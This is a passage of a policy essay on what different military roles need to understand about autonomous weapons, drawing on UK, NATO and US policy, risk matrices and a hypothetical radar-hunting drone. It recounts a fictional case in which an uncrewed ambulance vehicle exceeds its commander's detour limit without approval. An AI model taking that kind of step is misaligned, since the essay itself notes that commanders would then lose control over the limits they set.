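The British principle comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to understand them. The American principle uses the same vague terms, "appropriate" and "relevant", but the British document explains more about how to apply them.

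Under the ministry's policy, what a person must understand depends on their role and on the system. Some people may need to know only the general strengths and limits of AI. Others may need to know the system's purpose, the environments it suits and when not to use it. Still others may need to know how well it performs and how it can fail. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, so it allows auditors to examine either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable for the system.

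That last condition gives accountable officials a reason to ask questions, since they decide when the audit is good enough. It is less useful to a tactical commander, who may bear responsibility for an attack but have no say in the audit. The document also uses "may" for most of its examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular rank will be told a particular fact.

The ministry put the principles into practice with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal rulebook for developing, assuring and using AI throughout its life. Projects with a higher ethical risk rating need a higher level of approval. Defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, so it is clear whom to ask if a project has no plan for helping people understand its system. The people running the project still have to work out what a drone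 operator or a brigade commander should know about that system.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is less specific. Under its principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, but the principle doesn't specify who must understand them. It also allows checks at NATO level, national level or both. NATO members own most of the alliance's weapons, so a multinational headquarters may have to direct drones from several countries whose crews have learned quite different things about their drones.

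The Political Declaration is better on this point. Its signatories agree that personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limitations. The training should help them make judgments that suit the context and reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. A separate measure provides for relevant defence personnel to carry out the audits described earlier.

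The declaration thus separates two needs that the American phrase "relevant personnel" combines. A commander who approves a strike needs to know what the weapon can and cannot do, while an auditor needs to know where its training data came from. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

### Who is "relevant", and how much is "appropriate"?

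| Policy | Who must understand | What they must understand or be able to see | What it leaves undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09, interface | Trained operators | Who does what, system status, how to switch functions on and off | How much status information is enough |
| Directive 3000.09, training | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions | Which commanders, and in how much detail |
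| Directive 3000.09, transparency and "traceable" | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, data sources, development and operation | Who is relevant, and how much understanding is appropriate |
| Senate committee's bill | People controlling the weapon | Monitoring data | What data are adequate, and what to know before launch |
| UK principle | "Relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs | What each role needs for a given system |
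| NATO principle | Nobody specified | AI applications | Who must understand them, and how well |
| Political Declaration | People who use or approve military AI; relevant personnel for audits | Capabilities and limitations; methods, data and documents | How much understanding is sufficient |

The word "commanders" in the directive's training rule could mean the lieutenant whose platoon launches the drone, the general who directs the campaign or everyone in between. If a service trained the lieutenant thoroughly but gave the general a one-hour briefing, the directive would not settle whether the general had learned enough.

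There are good reasons to leave some of this open. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The information people need also varies, so a rule detailed enough for a ship's defensive gun would probably be wrong for a drone. The gun's operator has seconds to notice an error and needs a clear display, while the planner of a drone strike has hours and can read a test report.

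Technology also changes faster than policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be outdated six months after it is adopted. Horowitz said he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 directive to be adaptable for this reason. A fixed list of relevant jobs written in 2012 might have left out the people who now retrain a weapon's software between missions. A fixed list of facts could also lead staff to stop passing on anything that wasn't on it.

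These arguments support flexibility in a policy that covers hundreds of weapons, but they are much weaker for a single weapon that a force is about to field. By then the force knows the weapon's targets, its test results and roughly who will use it, so it can decide which people are relevant and what each needs. If it doesn't decide, the testers may assume the trainers will pass on the bad results, and the trainers may assume anyone who needed those results already has them. An inspector would also struggle to show anybody had broken the rule, because no one had committed to telling a particular person a particular fact.

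For weapons that go through senior review under the directive, this decision could be made during that review. Before approving the radar drone, officials must check that its training is adequate. They could also require the service to name who will receive the results of the five trials with a second transmitter, and to state whether those people will get the figures or only a warning. The 2023 text allows officials to ask for this but doesn't require them to.

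## Deciding what each role needs to know

A force can work out who is "relevant" and how much understanding is "appropriate" for a particular weapon by starting from the decisions people make about it. For each role, staff list the decisions, ask what could make each one wrong, and look for the information that would reveal the problem in time. The briefing for that role can leave out anything that couldn't change one of those decisions.

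A tactical commander deciding whether to launch the hypothetical radar-hunting drone needs to know whatever could change her decision. Another transmitter may be on near the target, and only the test results will show her how much that matters. She needs to ask the intelligence staff whether the radar has moved since yesterday. The drone may still be searching when friendly troops arrive, so she also needs to know how long it can fly and whether she can call it back. She doesn't need to know how the software stores its library of signals, because no answer would change her order.

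The method also reveals questions that nobody can answer. If the testers never flew the drone in a dust storm, someone should tell the commander, because she may be able to wait for clear weather.

### Seven roles

The officials who approve a weapon can demand the whole test file. For a weapon like the radar drone, the table covers the roles that come after approval.

| Role | Kinds of information | Form | When |
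| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Operating limits, live status, a little about internal workings | Checklist, display, practice with the weapon | In training, at launch and during use |
| Tactical commander | Operating limits, measured performance in the conditions she expects, live status if she can still recall the weapon | Two-page summary, and someone who can answer questions | Before she authorises the attack |
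| Planner | Operating limits, measured performance, internal workings that affect what the weapon attacks | Full test report, planning software | While choosing the area, time and targets |
| Higher commander | Operating limits, measured performance over many launches | Short briefing, list of trained units | Before releasing the weapon to units |
| Legal adviser | Operating limits, measured performance (above all, errors involving civilian objects), some internal workings | The legal review itself, including its reservations | On joining the staff, and during planning |
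| Maintainer | Internal workings, operating limits, live status from self-tests on the ground | Technical manual, inspection checklist | At every inspection |
| Nearby troops | Operating limits: where and when the weapon is active, and what sets it off | A few lines in their orders, a marked map | Before they move, and whenever the area changes |

An operator can launch in the wrong conditions, misread the display or stop the weapon too late, so she mostly needs practical information. In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026), an American F-15 instructor pilot considers uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. He wants each jet to send the operator every sensor reading with a confidence estimate, the sensor's type and position, and the time of the reading.

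A confidence figure can mislead an operator who hasn't learned what it measures. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The figure reflects how well the image fits what the software learned in training. It could be as high for a cardboard cut-out made to fool the sensor, or in fog that makes every vehicle look like a truck. The operator has to learn about fog and decoys in training, because the display may not show that either is present.

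The operator needs to know which of her commands the weapon will refuse. Hurley describes planners who forbid any change to the time a jet reaches its target, so the jet must be able to override an operator who tries to change it. An operator who first learns of the override in flight may mistake it for a fault.

Planners need more technical detail than the commanders they serve because they have to work out what else in the area the weapon might attack. As Hurley explains, they also turn a commander's intent into rules of engagement and special instructions for the crews. For instance, they might let an uncrewed jet help identify an aircraft but leave it to people to declare the aircraft hostile and give permission to fire. Hurley doubts that a machine can fill gaps in such orders from context, as a human wingman can, so a planner needs to know which unstated assumptions to spell out.

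The higher commander sees risks that no single unit would notice. If one launch in 100 ends in an attack on the wrong object, a unit that launches five drones will probably see no mistakes, but there would be about five in a campaign of 500 launches. This commander also has to know about the people who will use the weapon. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) observe that senior commanders may decide to deploy a system with only a general understanding of it and of the units that will receive it. Decisions within a unit can take account of which team members know the system best. Wood and Rebera expect superiors to withhold the system from a subordinate who lacks the judgment to use it, which superiors can't do without some record of who has trained on what.

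A staff legal adviser needs the reviewer's reservations and the test results as well as the conclusion. Boothby asks in the Lieber Institute article what would follow for a commander who authorises a mission with an AI system judged less than fully trustworthy, and the adviser can't begin to answer that from the conclusion alone.

The maintainer judges whether a given drone still matches the ones the testers flew. A scratched sensor cover might not matter, or it might mean the test results no longer apply to that drone. The maintainer therefore needs exact tolerances and software version numbers, but not the campaign plan.

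Nearby troops don't control the weapon, but they can walk into its search area or set it off. The CAPTOR mine, which the United States fielded in 1979, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says the mine's risk was low partly because friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. With the radar drone, a friendly air-defence battery would similarly need to know when to keep its own radar off.

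Troops also need to know what the weapon can't recognise. In their chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it has grown attached to him, but it follows him because a quirk in its programming favours familiar data. Soldiers who made a similar mistake about an armed vehicle could assume that it can recognise its own side and stand where it might fire on them.

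### The British guidance card

British military ethicists have made a shorter list with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Dstl's *How much understanding is sufficient?*, one of a set of discussion cards for teams that develop AI, defines appropriate understanding as the minimum that people need for safe and ethical use, given their responsibilities. This is close to starting from the decisions each person makes, and asking for the minimum discourages teams from giving everybody the full manual.

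The card then briefly describes what each of four groups needs to know. Operators need simple, practical knowledge of how the system behaves, how it fails and what its limits are. Decision-makers, who may rank above the operators, need a broader grasp of capabilities, ethics, strategic risks and governance. Supervisors need an overview of performance and risk, and developers need full technical documentation, including where the data came from.

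The card has no entry for planners, legal advisers, maintainers or nearby troops. The question at the top mentions commanders, but the answer groups them under "decision-makers". A project team that followed the card literally would teach the operator how the drone fails, but brief the tactical commander who authorises the launch on governance. She needs to know the failure conditions at least as much as the operator does, because she can choose another weapon.

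The card doesn't cover when people should receive the information, and it has little on what form the information should take. These gaps matter less in a discussion aid than they would in an order, and the card carries a disclaimer that it doesn't replace the ministry's ethical risk assessment or its rulebook, JSP 936. A team that wants to brief a real unit would have to do most of the work itself.

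### How commanders already use summaries

Commanders have long relied on technical work that they never see. One of the simplest summaries of such work is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of all shots fall. CNAS puts it at 3,300 feet for American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War. A commander could tell from that figure that a raid needed many bombers and would probably hit much besides the target. The figure does not show how far away the other half of the bombs landed, which would have mattered to people living nearby.

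Estimating collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians from a planned strike, is harder. The American method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction, has five levels. Analysts first confirm that the target is valid and check whether any civilian or protected building is within reach of the weapon's effects. If one is, they consider different weapons, fuzes and directions of attack, and then how nearby buildings would withstand the blast. At the fifth level they estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be nearby at the time of day planned for the strike. They can stop as soon as the risk is low enough.

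The commander receives the level, any casualty estimate and the restrictions that go with it, such as a particular bomb or fuze. She doesn't see the blast calculations. A high estimate can send the decision to a more senior officer, so the summary also determines who decides. The instruction states what the method leaves out, including weapon malfunctions and people passing by in cars or on foot.

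A summary for an autonomous weapon could follow the same pattern, with a short result, the conditions attached to it and a list of what it leaves out. But a collateral damage estimate starts from a known aim point, and the radar drone has none until it finds a signal. Analysts would have to consider everything in the search area that the drone might attack, including attacks on the wrong object, which the existing method largely leaves to others. They may also have data from only 50 flights of a new drone, whereas estimates for bombs draw on decades of trials and combat.

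With so little data, a single percentage would look more certain than it is. Devitt suggests giving commanders a range whose width shows how much the analysts know, though she adds that commanders should also understand the data behind it. She cites research in which uncertainty delayed decisions, and people decided faster after practicing with uncertain information without time pressure. That is a reason to introduce ranges in training, well before commanders see them in an operation.

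### Whether users need to know why

Researchers disagree about whether a summary should also explain why the weapon behaves as it does. Holland Michel wants military AI to be understandable as well as predictable. But the philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and that explanations of its outputs mainly help the engineers who design it and the people who investigate its failures.

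Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. An anti-radar missile homes in on certain signals, and a soldier who can predict that knows enough. If a more complex weapon is out of contact, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. Engineers could try to list its possible reasons in advance, but a list short enough to use would leave out cases that matter.

Explanations may not help much even when a person is watching. Wood describes an image classifier whose designers used heat maps to show which parts of a photograph had influenced it. For a photograph of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute", so a hurried operator could have found either convincing. He also fears that built-in explanations will persuade armed forces that anyone with general training can run any such system.

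Wood's alternative is to give each opaque system a dedicated handler who trains with it, as a soldier trains with a combat dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy. He could describe the sniff that means Buddy has found food as faster and more frantic, but that would mean little to a stranger who doesn't know how Buddy usually sniffs. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining Buddy's behavior but worse at predicting it.

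Wood uses the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 civilians aboard. He blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and doubts that a clearer explanation of the ship's software would have helped. CNAS attributes the disaster to overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented it. Neither Wood nor CNAS attributes it to the crew lacking an explanation of the software.

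Holland Michel's case is strongest where users can't predict the system's surroundings. He imagines a reliable drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Its users can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and that the useful question is what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle. But users can ask that only about obstacles they have thought of.

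Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, goes further and wants to ban weapons that their operators can't effectively understand. Such a rule would need a test of understanding. *Mystery Machines*, the UN disarmament research institute's 2020 announcement of Holland Michel's study, acknowledges that nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce the right thresholds. A force that adopted his standard would still have to decide what a sergeant must be able to explain, and to whom.

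Suppose the radar drone flies over open desert, within all its operating limits and with no second transmitter nearby. An oil company has recently put up a row of steel storage tanks. The enemy radar's signal bounces off them, and the drone follows the reflection and kills a worker. The testers never flew the drone near large metal structures, so the commander could not have learned of this failure from the list of known ones.

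She had everything Wood's standard requires that anyone could have supplied, but it did not help. Displaying the drone's reasons during the flight would not have helped either, because the display would have shown a correct match with an enemy radar. But one sentence in the planner's briefing might have saved the worker: "The drone flies towards the strongest matching signal and does not check what is there." A planner who knew that and had a recent photograph of the area might have considered reflected signals. After the attack, engineers would need the recorded signals and the software's reasons to find the cause, as Wood expects.

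The case supports giving planners and tactical commanders a plain account of how the weapon finds its targets, and leaving explanations of individual outputs mostly to engineers and investigators. Wood's position is compatible with this, because he accepts that knowing why a weapon makes certain choices might help soldiers learn its dos and don'ts faster. But the account has to make its gaps clear, because a commander with a neat explanation of how the drone works may trust it where nobody has tested it.

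For some weapons, even the engineers don't know what the software has learned to look for, so nobody can tell commanders. UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", since the data they meet in use differ from the data in development and testing. More explanation will not remove this danger, but a list of untested conditions gives commanders some warning, and a smaller search area or a shorter flight limits the harm from an unexpected failure.

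Wood and Rebera reach a similar conclusion about opaque systems, which brings Wood closer to Holland Michel's position. They argue that people should not deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those mistakes could be, and that people who understand it only partly should tightly limit where and when it operates.

Even then, they would by default leave an opaque system unused unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and overload deplete, and they would have a commander hand tasks to such a system when she expects to run out. They illustrate this with a meter that runs from 100 to 0, on which a commander who delegated only what she had to should end the day close to zero.

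That seems a risky target in war, because the enemy may attack that night, and exhausted people judge their own exhaustion poorly. It also affects when to disclose the weapon's limits. A commander who turns to the weapon only when she is overloaded can't study a test report then, so she must have learned those limits well beforehand.

Wood and Rebera also put great weight on the intuition that comes from getting to know a system. An experienced operator might well have felt uneasy about the new storage tanks. But a dog handler works with the same animal every day, whereas a one-way drone is destroyed in each live attack, so operators may see very few such attacks. Hurley raises a related worry about uncrewed jets. According to a 2024 report to Congress that he cites, Air Force officials expected training with these jets to be virtual, which would save on maintenance. He wants crews to fly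 with the real aircraft because live flights expose limitations that a simulator misses.

### Setting limits before launch

A commander who won't be able to intervene during an attack can write down her decisions beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes doing this in an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The military version would cover periods when a system acts too fast for people to follow, is out of contact, or does so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention.

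The commander would draft it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people who know the operation. They would first rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a fast system and speeding up a slow one until people could judge its behaviour. Devitt suggests nine headings for the document:

- what the system is, including its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions for its use
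- the missions it may carry out
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what, including troops working beside the system
- safety procedures
- recovery of damaged equipment
- records for a later review

Devitt would give people in different roles different depths of knowledge about an autonomous weapon. The commander who signs needs to know the system intimately, while senior leaders need a summary of the key decision points and mission limits. Troops beside the weapon may also have duties, such as watching what it does and intervening. Devitt borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine. In her view, a commander who signs after receiving only the facts that suit somebody else's agenda has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible.

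This makes the document a useful check on disclosure, because a commander can see which heading is empty and refuse to sign. However, none of the nine headings is for measured performance. Test results might appear under the conditions for use or the system's vulnerabilities, but a hurried staff could fill in every heading without them. Adding a tenth heading for measured performance would fix that.

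Devitt acknowledges that a good deal of evidence suggests advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that patients didn't foresee. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that a force can confine it to a few functions for which planning is feasible. Her answer is fair for a rescue robot in a mine, one of her examples. But a directive would not have helped with the storage tanks, because one written from the existing test results would have authorised the attack.

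Hepworth and colleagues take the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it differently. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The commander would give a machine a purpose, some limits and a list of events to report. This leaves more of the method to the machine than Devitt's directive does, which sets out bounded actions for a range of scenarios.

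In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle must carry a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover. She orders it to report if its risk of detection rises above a set level, and to send her a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission, route and main limits to her so she can catch any misunderstanding. A weapon could give the same kind of confirmation before launch.

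On the way, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway because the soldier could die if it waited. The commander approves the detour once contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues present this as initiative that a good human subordinate would show.

Before launch, the commander needs to know which of her limits the weapon may relax to complete the mission. An extra 2 per cent on an ambulance journey is easy to forgive, but a weapon that expanded its search area by as much could attack people she had meant to exclude.

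## Adjusting the detail to autonomy, risk and intended use

Briefings for the same role can differ greatly, depending mostly on how much the weapon does without its operator, how much harm it could do by mistake, and what the force intends to use it for. A tactical commander may need one page about a gun that defends her ship, but a long session with the testers before she launches a drone that picks its own targets.

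### Autonomy

Suppose the invented radar-hunting drone has three modes. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator picks a target from the signals the drone has found. In operator-supervised mode, the drone picks the target and the operator can call off the attack. In unsupervised mode, the drone flies beyond radio range, so nobody can call off the attack.

| Mode | What the display has to show during the attack | What the commander has to know before launch |
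| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Every signal the drone has found, where it comes from and how well it matches an enemy radar | Whether the drone can switch to another signal after the operator has picked one |
| Operator-supervised | Which signal the drone has picked, and how long the operator has to stop it | How often the drone picks wrongly, whether the operator has time to notice, and what happens if the link fails |
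| Unsupervised | Nothing, because there is no link | How often the drone picks wrongly, what else in the search area it might attack, how long it will search and what makes it give up |

Near the airfield, an enemy radar and a civilian air-traffic radar may both be transmitting. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator sees both signals on a map and can avoid attacking the civilian one, even if she doesn't know about the five trials with a second transmitter. In unsupervised mode, no operator checks the signals, so the commander needs to know the results of those trials before she gives the order.

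Supervised mode is the easiest to misjudge, because the operator can stop an attack only if she has enough time. If the drone picks its target from 1,000 metres away and dives at 50 metres a second, the attack lasts 20 seconds. Suppose the picture takes two seconds to reach the operator, she needs ten to compare it with her map, and her command takes two seconds to get back. She then has six seconds to spare. If the drone picks its target from 500 metres away, her command arrives four seconds too late, and the commander needs the briefing for an unsupervised weapon, even if the manual calls the drone supervised.

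Even a semi-autonomous weapon may depend on what its crew knows before launch. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense directive still counts them as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Crews can't apply those tactics reliably unless they know how wide an area the seeker searches and when it switches on.

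Under the directive, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs the senior approval required for autonomous weapons. Briefings could sensibly likewise cover the most autonomous mode the weapon might enter on a mission, for instance if jamming cuts its communications link.

A better briefing may not make up for losing the chance to intervene. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch proposal for commanders to exercise control at the planning stage. They accept that this may work for targets that planners can identify and map in advance. But they find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up later, and deeply problematic when civilians are present, because conditions can change while a weapon is circling.

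The briefing for an unsupervised weapon should state how long its information about the area is likely to stay accurate, because a commander can't predict from test results that a bus will stop beside the radar 40 minutes after launch. If traffic near the radar changes every half hour, a two-hour search is too long, however good the drone's test results are.

### Risk

The more harm a mistake could do, the more senior the person who should know about the risk beforehand. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) already applies this principle to all kinds of military equipment, and Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the standard.

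The 2012 text has been amended once, in a change dated 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1, Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version as current. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported that reviewers had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare any new edition in stages.

For each hazard, engineers choose a severity category and a probability level. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or disable them permanently and totally. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, a marginal one an injury that costs at least a day's work, and a negligible one something less. Environmental damage and financial loss also count. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable" over the life of an item, with a separate level for hazards that engineers have eliminated.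 The two ratings together give the risk level, as another NDIA briefing sets out:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

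The risk level determines who may accept the residual risk, the danger that remains after design and safety measures. Under an interim Pentagon instruction from November 2013, quoted in NDIA (2014), only the component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a service or agency, may accept high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects, may accept serious risks, and the manager of the individual project may accept medium and low ones. The Pentagon has since rewritten its acquisition instructions, so anyone applying the scheme should check the current titles.

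The official must accept the risk before the hazard endangers any people, equipment or surroundings. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must formally agree beforehand, according to the standard's text in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. This gives future users a voice and means someone on their side has read about the hazard. Medium and low risks don't require that agreement, so the users could easily miss them.

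One hazard is that the radar drone attacks a civilian transmitter and kills the people beside it. A death makes the severity catastrophic. If one launch in 100 takes place near a civilian transmitter, the drone attacks it in 60 per cent of those launches (the failure rate in the five trials), and people are close enough to be killed in half of those attacks, the probability is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.003 per launch. Each drone makes only one attack, so this is also the probability over its life.

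Example figures in an appendix to the standard put "occasional" between 0.001 and 0.01. A catastrophic, occasional hazard is a high risk, which neither the project manager nor the program executive officer can accept. The results of the five trials therefore have to go to the acquisition executive, and the users' representative has to agree.

Now suppose the force forbids launches within five kilometres of another transmitter, and expects only one launch in 2,000 to happen that close by mistake. The probability falls to 0.00015, which is "remote", and the risk becomes serious. The program executive officer may accept it, again with the users' agreement. To lower the risk to medium, the engineers would have to show a probability below one in a million, and 50 trials are far too few for that.

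The five trials are too few even to settle the first rating. Three failures in five are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. At 15 per cent, the probability before the new order would have been 0.00075 and the risk serious instead of high. The acquisition executive should hear about this uncertainty along with the rating.

A rating for the whole stock of drones also hides the most dangerous launches. A commander about to attack beside the airfield already knows that a civilian transmitter is nearby, so on the same assumptions her probability of killing someone there is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The acquisition executive needs the average because she is deciding for every drone the service buys, but the commander needs the 30 per cent figure and the conditions behind it. The matrix refers the hazard up to the right official but doesn't require anyone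 to tell the commander. A force could add a rule that the tactical commander's summary must include every serious or high risk that somebody has accepted, together with the circumstances that make it worse.

The standard also links risk to autonomy. The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, so engineers rate software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. The top category is for software that acts without anyone having a chance to detect an error and step in. If such software could cause a death, the developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they leave that work unfinished, they must report the software's contribution to the risk as high, which means that a senior official has to be told.

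Britain's JSP 936 gives each project an overall ethical risk rating, which determines the level of approval it needs. The American system rates each hazard separately, so different officials may accept a drone's high risk of hitting the wrong transmitter and its low risk of a battery fire. A project-wide rating is better for bringing a doubtful idea to senior officials early, because it can cover concerns other than accidents. But it is less useful for briefing a commander, because "high ethical risk" doesn't identify what she should avoid. A British project would still need a list of hazards as well as the rating.

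### Intended use

Directive 3000.09 decides which weapons need senior review largely by how the force intends to use them. Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions in the 2023 edition, which is still the latest, cover:

- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, from attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
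- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

All three may target only equipment ("materiel" in the directive). A gun that can shoot only at incoming missiles may waste ammunition or hit a friendly aircraft, but it doesn't have to distinguish combatants from civilians or recognise surrender. Its users therefore need less information about how it recognises targets than the users of a weapon that attacks people.

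Where the weapon is used matters because defenders know their own surroundings. The staff of a base can find out where the nearest road and flight path are and check whether the weapon's field of fire covers them. A drone crew searching enemy territory has much less information about the area. Time pressure matters because a ship might be lost if a person had to approve every shot. It also limits what anyone can usefully read during the attack.

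The second exemption was new in 2023. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the dog defended itself against equipment and not people. The reasoning is weaker than for a crewed ship, since no crew would die if the defence failed. The dog may also walk through a town, where its handlers would know less about what lies behind a target than the staff of a base would.

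Pentagon guidance must require officials to document, before formal development and again before fielding, why they consider a weapon exempt from review. Combatant commanders must then ensure that nobody uses or modifies the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. A base commander who moves a supervised gun forward to ambush enemy trucks is using it outside the exemption, but she may not realise this if she has heard only that the gun "didn't need review". Her briefing should include the reason for the exemption, which might take one sentence.

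Some weapons fall outside the directive altogether, including mines and cyber weapons. Forces that use them have to find their disclosure rules elsewhere.

### Fitting the rules to the context

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such factors. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) sort military uses of AI into 75 contexts, based on five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict (peace, the grey zone short of war, and high-intensity war). They want armed forces to interpret general principles such as transparency separately for each context.

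Their comparison of the sea and space shows why. An underwater vehicle works with noisy data and may have to identify a mine at once, so they want it to provide real-time explanations and confidence levels and to have fail-safe mechanisms. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and decisions about avoiding a collision usually take hours or days, so operators have time to review the calculations in detail before and after a manoeuvre.

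The scheme is a good prompt for staff who have copied a briefing from another service, but it is too coarse to settle what a particular commander needs. An attack by the radar drone over empty desert falls in the same context as one beside a busy airfield, because both are offensive, kinetic operations in the air during a war. Meerveld and Lindelauf don't intend the framework to produce automatic answers, and they acknowledge that real missions often fit more than one of its categories.

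Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, come closer to the difference between the desert and the airfield. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which treats risk as a product of several interacting conditions. A flood is worse where more people live beside the river, where their houses are flimsy and where nobody has built a barrier. For the radar drone, the four conditions might look like this:

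| Condition | For the radar drone | Who is likely to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A large warhead, a long flight, a tendency to pick the wrong signal | Testers and engineers |
| Exposure | Technicians and passengers at the airfield | Intelligence staff |
| Vulnerability | No warning, and no shelter near the radar | Intelligence staff, perhaps aid organisations |
| Response | A recall command, a no-fire zone, a limit on flight time | Planners and operators |

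The conditions can worsen one another. A long flight is more dangerous if the recall command doesn't work, and more dangerous still if the airfield gets busier in the evening. Blanchard and colleagues developed the method for international regulation, but it also reveals a practical problem within a force. No single person is likely to know all four conditions, so a commander who speaks only to the testers learns about only one of them.

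They also adjust the risk rating for the strength of the evidence. In their illustrative matrix, a major harm with a likelihood below 20 per cent counts as a low risk. If the evidence for that likelihood is weak, they would rate the risk as high, the same as for a major harm with a likelihood of 20 to 40 per cent and strong evidence. The estimate of 0.003 for the radar drone rests on five trials and two guesses, so the drone's risk rating would move from low to high.

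Without the adjustment, the two matrices disagree sharply. MIL-STD-882E rates the same 0.003 chance of a death as high. Blanchard and colleagues' matrix calls a 15 per cent chance of major harm "low", which is too lenient for a weapon that a force will launch hundreds of times. They offer the matrix only as a starting point and leave the real thresholds to negotiation. Still, the disagreement shows that "low risk" in a briefing means little unless the reader knows which matrix produced it.

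Amoroso and Tamburrini instead distinguish five levels by the amount of human control. At the first, a person finds the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests targets and a person chooses. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. At the fifth, it attacks with no further human involvement. They propose making the first two levels the default and requiring states to agree on any exceptions.

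The exceptions are if-then rules about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A person need only approve each attack if planners have already chosen and mapped the targets, or if the weapon operates in a desert or stretch of open sea where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Supervision is enough if the weapon protects a crewed ship or an occupied base from incoming shells and missiles, as the American Phalanx gun does. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they always count in favour of more control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would never allow the fifth level.

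A force could specify what information people need at each level. Someone who chooses between targets needs to see the alternatives, someone who approves a single target needs enough evidence to judge whether to refuse it, and a supervisor needs a warning in time to act. But the proposal is stricter than American policy, and would rule out the radar drone's unsupervised mode however well the force briefed the commander. It also requires weapons to provide explanations of their choices that operators can follow, and Wood considers such explanations mostly unhelpful to soldiers.

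### When the factors conflict

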